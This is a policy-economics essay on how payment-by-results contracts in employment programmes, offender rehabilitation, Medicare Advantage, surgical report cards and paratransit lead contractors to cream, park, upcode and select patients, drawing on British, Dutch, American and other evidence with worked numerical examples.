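Suppose Anna was an office manager until a year ago, while Ben has untreated depression and hasn't worked for six years. They claim the same benefit, so the contractor earns £4,000 for each of them who finds a lasting job.

Helping Anna costs £300 and raises her chance of a job from 30% to 45%, which is worth £600 to the contractor. Helping Ben costs £900 and raises his chance from 2% to 12%, which is worth £400. The contractor helps only Anna, because it would gain £300 on her and lose £500 on Ben.

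Ben becomes worth helping only if the price rises above £9,000. If that price applies to the whole group, the buyer's expected payment for Anna rises from £1,800 to £4,050, although she receives the same £300 of help. The buyer can then expect to pay £5,130 for the two of them, compared with £2,880 if it set separate prices of £4,000 for Anna and £9,000 for Ben.

A high price for people on sickness benefits gives contractors no more reason to help Ben, because he isn't in that group. Price groups work only if people in the same group have similar prospects. Even if the buyer sets all nine prices correctly for the average member of each group, contractors will still have a reason to neglect the members who are much harder to help.

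Carter and Whitworth tested whether they did. They used a large household survey, *Understanding Society*, to find people who resembled the members of four payment groups that together made up about 90% of referrals, and tracked their employment for roughly a year. Of the 528 people with complete records, 18% found work and kept it long enough that it would have triggered a payment.

A person's payment group barely predicted whether they would find lasting work. Personal characteristics, such as health and whether English was their first language, were better predictors. When Carter and Whitworth used these characteristics to rank people and divide them into ten equal bands, about 37% of the top band found lasting work, compared with fewer than 2% of the bottom band. Almost all the variation in predicted chances was within payment groups rather than between them.

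If the price were the same for everyone, a contractor could expect more than 18 times as much income from someone in the top band as from someone in the bottom band. The highest price among the nine payment groups was only 3.6 times the lowest.

The exact figures are uncertain. Each band contained just over 50 people, so the bottom one had about one success. Carter and Whitworth also tested their predictions on the same people they had used to make them, and the predictions would probably be less accurate for new clients. The test measures contractors' incentive to cream and park, not whether they did. A low chance of finding work also doesn't show how much difference help would make.

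Carter and Whitworth propose replacing the benefit-based groups with groups based on people's predicted chances of finding work, paying more for those with the lowest chances and less for those with the highest, within the same budget. Australia had used four such groups since 2009, though its system put some people in the wrong group and had to deal with gaming by contractors. Carter and Whitworth advise against going further and setting a separate price for each client, because predictions for individuals are too often wrong. This kind of statistical formula, known as risk adjustment, is more familiar from health care.

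Another option, *accelerator pricing*, requires no prediction. The buyer might pay £2,000 for each of the first 20 jobs per 100 clients and £8,000 for each job after that. A contractor can place people like Anna first, but it has to place people like Ben to earn the higher price. However, a contractor that doesn't expect to get past 20, perhaps because of a recession, has less reason to help anybody than it would at a flat £4,000.

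### Red, amber and green

Rees and colleagues interviewed four of the programme's main contractors, 14 of their subcontractors and eight other people who knew the industry, and held two focus groups. They found that contractors tended to ignore the nine payment groups when deciding whom to help and instead sorted clients by their own judgement of who was ready for work.

One subcontractor described a traffic-light system in which staff rated each client on the first day. A "green" client had an expected start date for a job and came in once or twice a week. An "amber" client could expect some activity at least once a fortnight, while a "red" client might get a phone call once a month. The subcontractor said that people avoided the word "parking", but that it was happening.

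Other interviewees gave different explanations. One said that a client who first needed treatment for drug or alcohol problems might look parked to an outsider, even though nobody could do much about employment until the treatment had worked. Another blamed inexperienced advisers who had too many clients and didn't know which specialist to send them to. A better price alone wouldn't correct that kind of neglect.

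The interviews also suggest that benefit type could be a poor guide to need. Some clients in the highest-priced groups needed little help, which made them ideal for a contractor. Some clients on ordinary unemployment benefit had serious undiagnosed mental illness.

The programme's statistics are consistent with parking. By March 2013, just under 11% of referrals had led to a payment for a lasting job. Disabled clients did worse than other clients in all 40 contracts. Young lone parents did worse than other young people in most contracts, although older lone parents tended to do better than other clients of their age.

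Rees and colleagues acknowledge that such figures can't prove parking, since disabled people face obstacles to work that good support may not remove. They also argue that well-chosen prices would have produced similar job rates in every payment group. Similar job rates seem too strict a test of the prices. A client with a 5% chance of earning the contractor £12,000 is worth £600 on average, and so is one with a 15% chance of earning it £4,000. Job rates can therefore differ threefold even when the contractor has no reason to prefer either client.

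Official research produced findings similar to those from the interviews. An early evaluation commissioned by the ministry concluded that "providers are engaging in creaming and parking, despite the differential payments regime". According to Recruiter's *DWP fails to incentivise Work Programme providers to support ‘harder-to-help claimants’* (2014), the interim evaluation found no clear relationship between clients' payment groups and the support they received. Most clients in a later official study were satisfied with their support and thought it suited their needs, but they could not easily tell what the contractor was doing for other clients.

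### What the Work Programme achieved

In July 2014 the National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* reported that performance had improved after a poor start and now matched that of earlier schemes. However, *Auditors and boroughs criticise employment programme* (Peters, 2014) reports that the auditors found no improvement over previous schemes for harder-to-help groups, whom the nine prices were supposed to protect.

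Even the measure of jobs found was flawed, because a contractor's score improved when the ministry sent it fewer clients. The ministry's preferred measure divided jobs by referrals, but a job can come long after the referral that led to it. For example, a contractor might achieve 1,500 lasting jobs this year, mostly for clients who joined last year. Dividing those jobs by only this year's referrals gives a score of 15% with 10,000 new clients and 30% with 5,000.

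Contractors could earn bonuses for high scores. BBC News' *'Flawed' Work Programme contracts costing millions, watchdog says* reports that the auditors warned the contracts would oblige the ministry to pay bonuses to even the worst performers, which would likely cost £31 million in 2014–15. The ministry disputed the figures and said it hadn't paid any bonuses.

The Public Accounts Committee urged the ministry to use control groups to measure how many jobs the programme had added. The ministry later published an impact assessment that compared people eligible for the programme with similar people who became unemployed too late to join, after referrals ended in 2017. According to the Department for Work and Pensions review, the programme added an average of 46 days in work and off benefits over two years, about 6% of the period. Each £1 the ministry spent returned an estimated £0.83 in that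 time, and a projected £1.76 over four years.

According to the programme's own statistics, around a third of clients achieved a job outcome and 39 of the 40 contracts met their minimum performance level. Those figures include clients who would have found work anyway.

The 46 days are better evidence of the programme's effect, but they cover only one large payment group, people aged 25 and over who had been looking for work for at least a year, and only near the end of the scheme. The comparison was with no programme at all, so it shows that the help did some good but not whether the same help would have done more under a different payment rule.

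### Moving to full payment by results in the Netherlands

Dutch contracts are a better test of the payment rule because the rule changed while much else stayed the same. Between 2002 and 2005, the agency that ran the country's unemployment and disability insurance assigned about 244,000 people to private contractors. At first it typically paid half the price as a fixed amount and half when a client found a job. It gradually moved to paying the whole price on placement, and by 2005 more than half of the contracts worked that way.

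Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, compared how results changed for types of client whose contracts switched payment rules and for types whose contracts didn't. Contractors couldn't negotiate the payment rule, and when they bid they knew what type of client to expect but not which individuals.

Contractors placed 43% of clients in jobs under the new contracts, which paid entirely by results, and 32% under contracts that paid partly by results. Most of that gap arose because the agency had mainly chosen people with good prospects for the new contracts. After allowing for this and for general trends, Koning and Heinrich estimate that full payment by results raised the placement rate by about two percentage points.

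Placements in jobs with contracts of 6 to 12 months rose by almost three points, while placements in longer jobs didn't rise. Contractors were paid when they placed a client in a job that met the minimum length, so they gained nothing by waiting for a longer one. A short job may still lead to a better one, but the data can't show how often it did.

For people on unemployment insurance, Koning and Heinrich found that placements rose by nearly three percentage points, with no sign of extra selection or parking. For people on disability insurance, they found no clear increase in placements, and the share whom contractors sent back to the agency as unsuitable rose by about 1.4 points. Contractors could legally return clients, but one that did so often might not win another contract. The share of disabled clients who never started for other reasons also rose, by 5.5 points. Some of them may have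 found work already, but contractors may have quietly discouraged others.

Nobody had recorded how much help each client received, so Koning and Heinrich tested for parking indirectly. If a contractor concentrates on its best prospects, those people should find work sooner. Among disabled clients who found jobs, full payment by results shortened the search by nearly a fifth, more than a higher placement rate would explain. For clients as a whole, the evidence was consistent with no parking.

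Selection was also more common in groups of fewer than 50 clients, probably because small groups are riskier for the contractor. If a contractor has ten clients who each have a 10% chance of getting a job, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them will, and under full payment by results the contractor would then earn nothing. With 50 such clients, that chance falls to about one in 200.

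These findings suggest using full payment by results for easier clients and a more secure form of payment for harder ones. After 2007 the Dutch agency did nearly the opposite, taking the clients with good prospects back in house and leaving the harder ones to private contractors.

Price competition may also have done damage. *The design of the Work Programme in international context* (Finn, 2011) reports complaints that as Dutch prices fell, contractors dropped expensive services, especially longer training courses.

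### American job training and the timing of results

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 gave American states and local councils money for training programmes, with rewards for meeting performance standards. The programmes were voluntary, unlike the Dutch and British schemes, so local staff had some say over who got in.

The economists Heckman and Smith followed applicants through the stages of admission. According to Koning and Heinrich's summary of their work, factors beyond the staff's control influenced who got through more than cream-skimming did. Finn, drawing on other research, describes cherry-picking under the act as extensive until officials refined the standards. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. One refinement lowered the standard for agencies that served specific hard-to-help groups, so they could accept such people without harming their chance of a reward.

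Courty and Marschke found clearer evidence of gaming in the timing of results. Local agencies had some freedom over when to record that a client had left the programme, and only clients who had left counted towards the standard. Agencies were more likely to delay recording unsuccessful clients in poor years, and recorded more of them in good years, when they were confident of meeting the standard.

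Suppose an agency earns an award if 60% of the people who leave its program have jobs. It has 60 clients with jobs and 50 without. If it records all of them as leaving this year, its rate is 54.5% and it gets no award. If it delays recording the exits of ten unemployed clients until next year, its rate is exactly 60%. The delay doesn't help anyone find a job, and staff have spent time scheduling exits that they could have spent helping clients.

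The Dutch contracts gave contractors much less reason to do this, because each placement earned the same amount whether or not the total passed a threshold. But paying for every placement doesn't solve the problem of short jobs. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith concluded from the American evidence that programmes' short-term and long-term effects weren't strongly related. A buyer that pays for early job outcomes may therefore reward the wrong contractors, even if it subtracts the jobs people would have found anyway.

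### Public agencies, private firms and charities

Evidence from Germany, France and Britain only partly supports the view that charities and public agencies are less likely than companies to park clients.

In Germany, the long-term unemployed were more likely to find work through the public agency than through private ones, a sign that private agencies were choosing easier clients. Research described in the Department for Work and Pensions review found that this gap was much larger between 1995 and 2002 than in later years. In 2002 Germany introduced vouchers that unemployed people could take to any private agency, and that paid the agency more for placing someone who had been out of work for a long time. The vouchers may have reduced creaming, although Germany also reorganised its employment services in the same period.

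A French randomised trial compared intensive help from private contractors, intensive help from the public employment service, and ordinary support. After six months, the rate at which people left unemployment for work was 4.2% higher with the private programme than with ordinary support, and 9.1% higher with the public one. The private contractors received 30% of their payment at the start. The researchers suggest that this encouraged them to enrol as many people as possible, while the public service had limited resources and nothing to gain from enrolling many people.

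In Britain, Rees and his colleagues found that the type of organisation made less difference than they might have expected. Private companies held 35 of the 40 Work Programme contracts, but charities faced the same pressure to cut costs and meet targets. One subcontractor they interviewed was uncomfortable with parking clients but did it to reach its targets.

Studies elsewhere are inconclusive. A Danish randomised trial with unemployed graduates found no difference between public and private services. In Flanders, private firms did slightly better than the public service, but they may have had easier clients. The public agencies weren't paid per job placement, so none of these comparisons can separate the effect of the type of organisation from the effect of how it was paid.

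### How much to pay at the start

A joining fee gives a contractor some income before any results arrive, which matters most to small organisations that can't borrow easily. The fee doesn't make helping Ben more profitable. With a £500 fee, the contractor would be glad to enrol him, but spending £900 on his support would still bring in only £400.

Australia had this problem in the early years of its Job Network, set up in 1998. Finn reports that joining fees were high enough for contractors to make a profit while getting few people into work, and that many clients rarely saw anyone. From the third round of contracts, the government replaced the single joining fee with payments for specific services. It also gave contractors a separate account that they could spend only on reducing clients' barriers to work, so they couldn't keep that money if they parked a client.

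Wisconsin made a more expensive mistake in 1998 and 1999 by reimbursing contractors' costs up to a limit and letting them keep part of whatever they didn't spend. A contractor could therefore profit by giving people less help. The number of people on welfare fell sharply, and one contractor made more than $9 million. From 2000, the state paid bonuses for measured performance instead of unspent money.

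The Department for Work and Pensions review found contracts in which outcomes determined from 30% to more than 90% of the payment, and found no share that worked best everywhere. Studies mostly compare payment by results with public provision or with no programme, so they can't show how it compares with other ways of paying a contractor. Several people interviewed for the review thought the Work Programme had tied too much of the payment to outcomes, because contractors with little money up front had to borrow, and smaller ones dropped out.

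Britain has since relied less heavily on outcome payments. During the pandemic the ministry temporarily covered contractors' expenses through cost-plus contracts. The Work and Health Programme replaced the Work Programme in 2017, and Restart, for people out of work for at least nine months, followed in 2021. Neither programme had an impact evaluation when RAND Europe did its research for the review in late 2021 and early 2022.

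### Counting reconvictions

Governments also pay by results to reduce reoffending. The simplest measure is whether a former prisoner goes a year without another conviction. Like getting a job, this is a yes-or-no result, so contractors have little chance of being paid for helping prolific offenders. Someone who would normally be convicted five times in a year is very unlikely to avoid conviction altogether, however good the support. If that person is convicted in the first month, the contractor has already lost the payment and has no financial reason to keep helping.

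In an invented example, prolific offenders average five reconvictions a year and occasional offenders one every two years. Support reduces both rates by a fifth. If reconvictions occur at random, the chance of a year without one is *e*⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the average number per year. Support raises that chance from 0.7% to 1.8% for prolific offenders and from 61% to 67% for occasional offenders.

With 100 people in each group, support prevents 100 reconvictions among the prolific offenders and ten among the occasional ones. The table shows the extra income the contractor would earn from providing that support under three payment rules.

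| Payment rule | 100 prolific offenders | 100 occasional offenders |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 for each person with no reconviction | £5,800 | £31,900 |
| £500 for each reconviction prevented | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| Half of each payment | £27,900 | £18,400 |

If support costs £150 a person, or £15,000 for each group, a contractor paid on the yes-or-no measure will help only the occasional offenders, even though spending the same money on the other group would prevent ten times as many reconvictions.

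The scheme at Peterborough prison avoided this by counting reconvictions. Under such a rule, a contractor still has a reason to help someone who has already been convicted once, because preventing the next conviction is worth just as much. But in the example, at £500 for each reconviction prevented, support for the occasional offenders no longer pays for itself. A simple count also gives shoplifting the same weight as a serious assault.

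The later English probation contracts, part of a reform called Transforming Rehabilitation, paid on both measures. In the example, paying half of each amount makes it worthwhile for the contractor to support everybody, but if support cost £200 a person, the contractor would again leave out the occasional offenders.

At £150 a person, preventing a reconviction costs £150 among the prolific offenders and £1,500 among the occasional ones. A buyer that cares only about the total number of reconvictions would therefore do better to pay by the count alone. Adding the yes-or-no payment, so that both groups are supported, makes sense if the buyer also values a person giving up crime altogether.

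Both measures can change for reasons unrelated to the contractor, including chance. The 100 occasional offenders would average 50 reconvictions in a year without support, but the total would often fall below 43 or rise above 57 by chance. A fall of ten in one year is therefore weak evidence that the support worked. The buyer needs data on many more people, and a comparison group to allow for changes in policing and the courts.

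The National Audit Office's *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015) drew on research into the Ministry of Justice's rehabilitation pilots, which preceded the probation reform. Amyas Morse, the office's head at the time, said the extra risk and cost of payment by results might be justified if it produced new solutions to stubborn problems, but that governments needed credible evidence that it did.

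## Paying for health care by mixed formula and patient risk

Health insurers and hospitals can often tell in advance which patients will be expensive, much as the Work Programme's contractors could tell which clients were unlikely to find a job. Far more money is at stake in health care. Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, will pay private insurers a projected $615 billion in 2026. The figure is from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

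### Paying by the patient, by the cost, or both

Under *capitation*, the buyer pays a fixed sum per patient per year, and the contractor keeps whatever it doesn't spend. The contractor gains by preventing illness and dropping useless tests. It also gains by withholding useful care, and when expensive patients go elsewhere.

The opposite approach is to pay for each consultation, test and operation (*fee-for-service*), or to reimburse whatever the treatment cost. A contractor paid this way has no reason to avoid sick people, who may bring in the most income, but it also has little reason to limit their treatment.

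A mixed payment combines the two:

payment = *F* + *s* × actual cost

*F* is a fixed sum per patient, and *s* is the share of the actual cost that the buyer reimburses. The payment is capitation if *s* is 0, and full reimbursement if *s* is 1 and *F* is 0.

The economists Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire made an early case for the mixture in 1986. The doctor in their model cares about both the patient and the hospital's profit. In a simplified version, suppose the doctor values a dollar of benefit to the patient as much as 60 cents of profit. Under capitation, each extra dollar of treatment costs the hospital a dollar, so the doctor stops when another dollar of treatment would bring the patient less than about $1.67 of benefit. Under full reimbursement, the doctor continues until more treatment would bring no benefit. The buyer wants the doctor to stop when an extra dollar of treatment brings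 a dollar of benefit. That happens if the hospital bears 60 cents of each extra dollar, so the best *s* is 0.4. The less weight the doctor gives to the patient, the larger *s* should be.

Joseph Newhouse, another health economist, argued in 1996 that buyers face a trade-off between efficient treatment and patient selection, and that a mixed formula can balance the two. Suppose one patient costs $2,000 a year to treat and another costs $10,000. The buyer sets *F* so that a contractor treating both breaks even.

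| Share reimbursed (*s*) | Fixed sum (*F*) | Profit on the $2,000 patient | Loss on the $10,000 patient | Kept from each $1,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.25 | $4,500 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $750 |
| 0.5 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| 0.75 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $250 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Raising *s* shrinks the contractor's gain from avoiding the expensive patient and its reward for saving money in the same proportion. The mixture can still be better than either extreme, because both take effort. Suppose avoiding the patient would cost the contractor $1,500, and a change that saves $1,000 would cost it $300. With *s* at 0.65, the contractor would gain only $1,400 from avoiding the patient, so it accepts the patient. It would keep $350 of the saving, so it makes the change. Under capitation it would avoid the patient and make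 the change, and under full reimbursement it would do neither.

This doesn't always work. If the contractor could deter the patient at a cost of $500, the buyer would have to raise *s* above 0.875 to prevent it, and the contractor would then keep less than $125 of the $1,000 saving. The buyer might do better to pay more for the expensive patient instead.

### How risk adjustment sets the price

*Risk adjustment* means paying more for patients whose recorded traits predict higher costs. Medicare uses it to pay *Medicare Advantage* plans, the private plans that people can choose instead of the traditional programme. In 2025, about 35 million people, 55% of those eligible, were enrolled in these plans. Traditional Medicare pays a fee for each service, while a private plan receives a sum for each member and must cover the same basic care.

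*How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) describes the four-step formula that Medicare introduced in 2004.

1. Medicare collects each person's recorded traits, such as age, sex and the diagnoses that doctors reported the year before. The formula reduced about 15,000 diagnosis codes to some 70 groups of diseases. A person was either in a group or not, whether doctors had reported the disease once or a hundred times.
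2. Using data from the traditional programme, statisticians estimate how much each trait adds to a person's spending in the following year.
3. They add up these amounts for each person and divide by the average, which gives a *risk score*. A score of 1 means average predicted costs.
4. Medicare multiplies the score by a benchmark for the person's county to get the payment.

In an invented example, the benchmark is $10,000. A 75-year-old woman scores 0.45 for her age and sex, 0.35 for heart failure and 0.1 for diabetes, for a total of 0.9. Her plan therefore receives $9,000 a year, twice what it would get for a healthy woman of the same age.

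In the 1980s and 1990s, the formula relied mainly on demographics and explained about 1% of the variation in people's spending. The 2004 formula explained 11%. A formula doesn't have to predict costs that nobody can foresee, such as those from a car accident, because insurers can't use them to avoid patients. It is better judged against the variation that insurers can predict, which two reviews cited by Brown and colleagues put at at least 20% to 25% of the total.

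### Choosing people who cost less than their scores

Medicare Advantage plans must accept anyone in their area who applies. Even so, studies of the old formula suggested that people who switched to private plans had cost 20% to 37% less than similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare. The government hoped the 2004 formula would stop it from overpaying for the people who switched.

Brown and colleagues use a simple example to show why it might not. Put into dollars, the example has three equally common types of people. Healthy people cost $5,000 a year, people whose cancer is in remission cost $6,000, and people having chemotherapy cost $13,000. Without risk adjustment, the government pays $8,000 for everyone. The insurer seeks out healthy people, and the government overpays by $3,000 for each.

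With risk adjustment, the government pays $5,000 for a healthy person and $9,500 for anyone with cancer, which is the average for the two cancer groups. The insurer now does best by seeking out people in remission, because the government overpays by $3,500 for each of them, more than it did without risk adjustment.

If the two cancer groups cost $7,000 and $12,000 instead, the overpayment falls to $2,500. Whether risk adjustment saves money therefore depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score. Actual costs vary much more among sicker people. An insurer can't make more than $3,500 on someone with a score of 0.5, because that is the whole payment and care can't cost less than zero. If it could avoid the most expensive tenth of people with a score of 5, it would make more than $9,000 on each of the others.

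To test this, Brown and colleagues used a national survey of Medicare members from 1994 to 2006, linked to their medical bills. They compared people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed, before and after the formula changed. The data included more than 1,500 switches. For the earlier years, they calculated the scores people would have had under the new formula.

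Before 2004, switchers' risk scores averaged 0.305 below those of people who stayed. The gap shrank by about a third under the new formula, so insurers were enrolling people with more recorded illness. But switchers had cost $2,847 a year less than stayers before the change, and that difference hardly moved afterwards, so they had become over $1,200 cheaper relative to their risk scores.

One disease group, which combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer at a single price, offers a clue to how this happened. Breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer, and after 2004 women in this group became more likely to join private plans, but men didn't. Insurers can aim advertising at women far more easily than they can read medical records. Brown and colleagues don't know for certain what insurers did, and some of the pattern may come from patients' own choices.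 Sicker members of private plans were less satisfied than healthier ones and more likely to leave.

The cost of this to the government is less certain. Using death rates as a stand-in for costs, Brown and colleagues estimate that overpayment due to selection rose by $317 per member per year. The government also raised payments to all plans at about the same time, partly to soften the effect of the new formula. Including those raises, the total increase was between $736 and $988. An earlier version of the paper claimed more strongly that risk adjustment had raised overpayments, but the published version reports only that they found no evidence of a net reduction.

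The study also stops in 2006, before the new formula had fully replaced the old one. In later research, MedPAC found almost the same degree of selection in 2007 and 2008, while McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse found that it had declined. By then plans were receiving about 13% more than traditional Medicare would have spent even on an average member, so they had less need to select members.

### Making patients look sicker

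An insurer can also raise the scores of the patients it already has. In the earlier example, if the woman's doctor records "diabetes with complications" instead of "diabetes", her plan might receive $2,000 more. This practice is called *upcoding*. Researchers use the term *coding intensity* for the overall difference in how many diagnoses plans record.

Differences in how private plans and the traditional programme record illness are hard to measure, because their members might also differ in health. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at average risk scores for whole local markets. Suppose private plans' share of a county's Medicare members grows from 20% to 30%, and nobody's health changes. If both programmes recorded illness in the same way, the county's average score would stay the same no matter who had switched. If private plans produce scores 10%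 higher for the same people, the average rises by about 1%.

Using this logic, Geruso and Layton estimate that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would in traditional Medicare. The highest scores came from the insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as those that doctors own, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). That makes sense, because the insurer receives the extra payment but a doctor has to record the diagnosis.

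Higher scores can occur without fraud. Most doctors in traditional Medicare earn nothing by listing every condition, so their records may be incomplete, and a private plan's fuller record could be more accurate. But Medicare calculates its prices from traditional Medicare's records. If doctors there record only the more serious cases of a disease, the price reflects the cost of serious cases, and a plan that finds mild cases gets the same price for each.

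*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks plans' contracts by how many diagnoses they add for people who have just left traditional Medicare, compared with other contracts in the same area. Members of the highest-ranked contracts were less likely to receive the procedures and prescriptions that their diagnoses call for. One would expect this if some of the added conditions were mild or didn't exist.

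### The overpayment in 2026

MedPAC projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on people in private plans in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in the traditional programme, a difference of 14%. Selection accounts for $57 billion and coding for $22 billion. Without those two effects, private plans would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than the traditional programme.

MedPAC defines selection to include any reason members cost less than their scores predict. For example, some people dislike going to the doctor and don't mind a plan with a limited choice of hospitals. The $57 billion therefore measures how far off the prices are, not how hard insurers try to pick their members.

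The year before, MedPAC projected a difference of 20%. It attributes the fall mainly to newer data on risk scores and to a revised formula, V28, which Medicare phased in between 2024 and 2026 to reduce the effect of coding. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, applied V28 to 2021 data and found that it lowered scores by 5.8% on average, with large differences between insurers. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, call for research on how insurers will respond. Insurers may find new conditions worth recording.

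Medicare also cuts every private plan's scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires. MedPAC estimates that scores in 2026 will be 10% too high before this cut and 4% too high after it. The uniform cut is crude because it takes 5.9% from a plan that records diagnoses just as traditional Medicare does, yet leaves a plan whose scores are 20% too high still about 13% over. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, and eight insurers had scores more than 20% too high.

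Supporters of private plans dispute the estimates. Buck wrote the memo *MedPAC – with a grain of salt* (2026) for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage. The memo cites an analysis, by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, that put the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. If that figure is comparable with MedPAC's 4%, the estimated cost of coding falls from $22 billion to about $8–11 billion, but the larger estimate for selection does not change.

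The Better Medicare Alliance (2026) also objects that MedPAC compares two very different models of care and ignores the benefits that private plans provide. Plans do have to cap what members pay out of pocket, which traditional Medicare doesn't do, and many cover dental care or glasses. In 2026, plans will receive an average of $2,660 per member to fund such extras.

But this argument is about whether the extra money is well spent, not how much there is. MedPAC says nobody has the data to judge, because insurers don't report how much members use many of the extra benefits. Everyone on Medicare, including people in the traditional programme, helps pay for these benefits through premiums that are about $175 a year higher.

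### Surgeons with published death rates

A published score can have the same effect as a payment. In December 1990, New York State began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for each surgeon. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient usually learns more about the patient's condition than the database records.

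A surgeon might have 100 patients who look equally ill on paper, but he can see that 90 of them have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and the other ten have a 20% risk. If he operates on everyone, 3.8 patients die on average. If he turns away the ten high-risk patients, his published death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%. But if 30% of those ten would die without the operation, average total deaths rise to 4.8.

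Early studies of New York found that deaths after bypass surgery had dropped dramatically, and attributed the drop to the reports. But a study that counts only patients who had the operation can't show whether deaths fell because surgery improved or because surgeons chose lower-risk patients.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore also followed elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, a group that surgeons can't select by declining to do a bypass. The researchers used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, and took patients' hospital use in the previous year as a measure of how ill they were.

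After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states were 2.4% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would have predicted, while heart attack patients showed no such drop in severity. Heart attack patients also became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, on a base of about 13%, but the whole increase was among those who hadn't been in hospital the year before.

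The reports made sicker patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. But hospital spending rose, healthier patients gained no measurable benefit, and sicker ones did worse overall. Among patients who had been in hospital the previous year, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues also estimate that the death rate rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33%, but this result is on the margin of statistical significance.

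The study covers only the first few years, so it would have missed improvements that took longer. It also relies on two states and on the assumption that their heart patients would otherwise have followed the national trend. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) notes another difficulty: patients start choosing surgeons at the same time as surgeons start choosing patients. The blog post cites later work by Chen and Meinecke and concludes that report cards affect both selection and quality only when the public can see them.

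Other schemes have had different results. The review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* includes a study from Cleveland, where, after hospitals' results became public, death rates fell no faster than in the rest of the state.

Surgeons say they avoid risky patients. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the reports. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a recent review, describes a New York survey that asked surgeons about two equally risky patients, one who needed a bypass and one who needed surgery for a torn aorta. The state didn't publish results for the aortic surgery. Two-thirds said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Since the risk was the same, publication is the most obvious reason for the difference, although a torn aorta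 is also more urgent.

Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* that Pennsylvania surgeons with poor ratings or none lost patients, while highly rated surgeons didn't gain any. If so, a surgeon stands to lose much more from a few unlucky deaths than they would gain from a few unlikely successes. Even a perfectly fair adjustment for risk wouldn't remove this reason to turn down the most dangerous cases.

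### How fine the price should be

Adjusting payment for a patient trait removes the contractor's reason to avoid patients with that trait, but not its reason to avoid patients for traits the formula omits. It also gives the contractor a reason to falsify or exaggerate the trait in patient records. Adding a trait to the formula is therefore worthwhile only if the selection it prevents would do more harm than the inaccurate records it encourages.

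According to UT Austin, Geruso advises giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. But this gives contractors a reason to avoid patients who really have those conditions. Suppose a condition adds $3,000 a year to a patient's costs, and the buyer pays only $1,000 extra for it. A contractor that invents a case now gains $1,000 instead of $3,000, but it loses $2,000 on every genuine one. Lower weights make the most sense for conditions that are vague and cheap to treat. A broken hip is much harder to invent than mild depression, so the buyer can safely pay its full predicted cost.

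Most formulas in use, including Medicare's, are designed to predict costs as accurately as possible. The economists Glazer and McGuire argued in 2000 that buyers should instead set each payment according to how contractors will respond to it.

Buyers can also combine risk adjustment with the mixed payment by paying half of the predicted cost and half of the actual cost. In the cancer example, the overpayment for a person in remission falls from $3,500 to $1,750. A diagnosis that adds $2,000 to the predicted cost and nothing to the actual cost raises the payment by only $1,000. As before, the mixed payment also halves the reward for keeping costs down.

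For Medicare, this would require reliable figures on the actual cost of each member's care. MedPAC finds that the care records that private plans submit are incomplete. An insurer that owns clinics could also raise its recorded costs by paying them more, so Medicare would have to check those prices as well as the diagnoses.

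## Limiting refusals and finding cherry-picking in the records

Even Medicare's detailed formula pays too much for some patients and too little for others. A buyer who can't price every job correctly can also limit which jobs the contractor may turn down, and check the records for signs that it is still picking the easy ones. These controls cost money, and contractors can often evade them.

### How a duty to accept turns into delay

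A contract can easily require the contractor to accept every eligible request, but the contractor still has a reason to avoid jobs that lose money. In the three-job example, a long trip pays $30 and costs $54.40. If the contractor accepts the trip but runs so late that the passenger gives up, it loses the fee and avoids the cost, just as if it had refused. It could also offer her a pick-up at a time she didn't want, such as the middle of the afternoon, when a driver already on the payroll has nothing else to do. The trip would then add only $14.40 in mileage costs, so the contractor would make $15.60.

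American paratransit rules allow some of this, since an agency may move a pick-up up to an hour earlier or later. *The Current State of Transportation for People with Disabilities in the United States* quotes a 2002 federal review that describes the possible effect in Rochester, New York, where a ride could last an hour. A rider who had to be at work at 9 would have to request a 7 o'clock pick-up, in case the agency moved it to 8. But the agency could also move it to 6 without refusing her the trip, and she might then arrive two hours early.

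The Federal Transit Administration says that denials, late service and excessively long rides can all break the law, but it has limited ability to detect them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the administration selected few agencies a year for specialised paratransit reviews, generally based on complaints, media reports and past experience, with no documented criteria. An agency whose passengers have given up complaining could easily escape notice.

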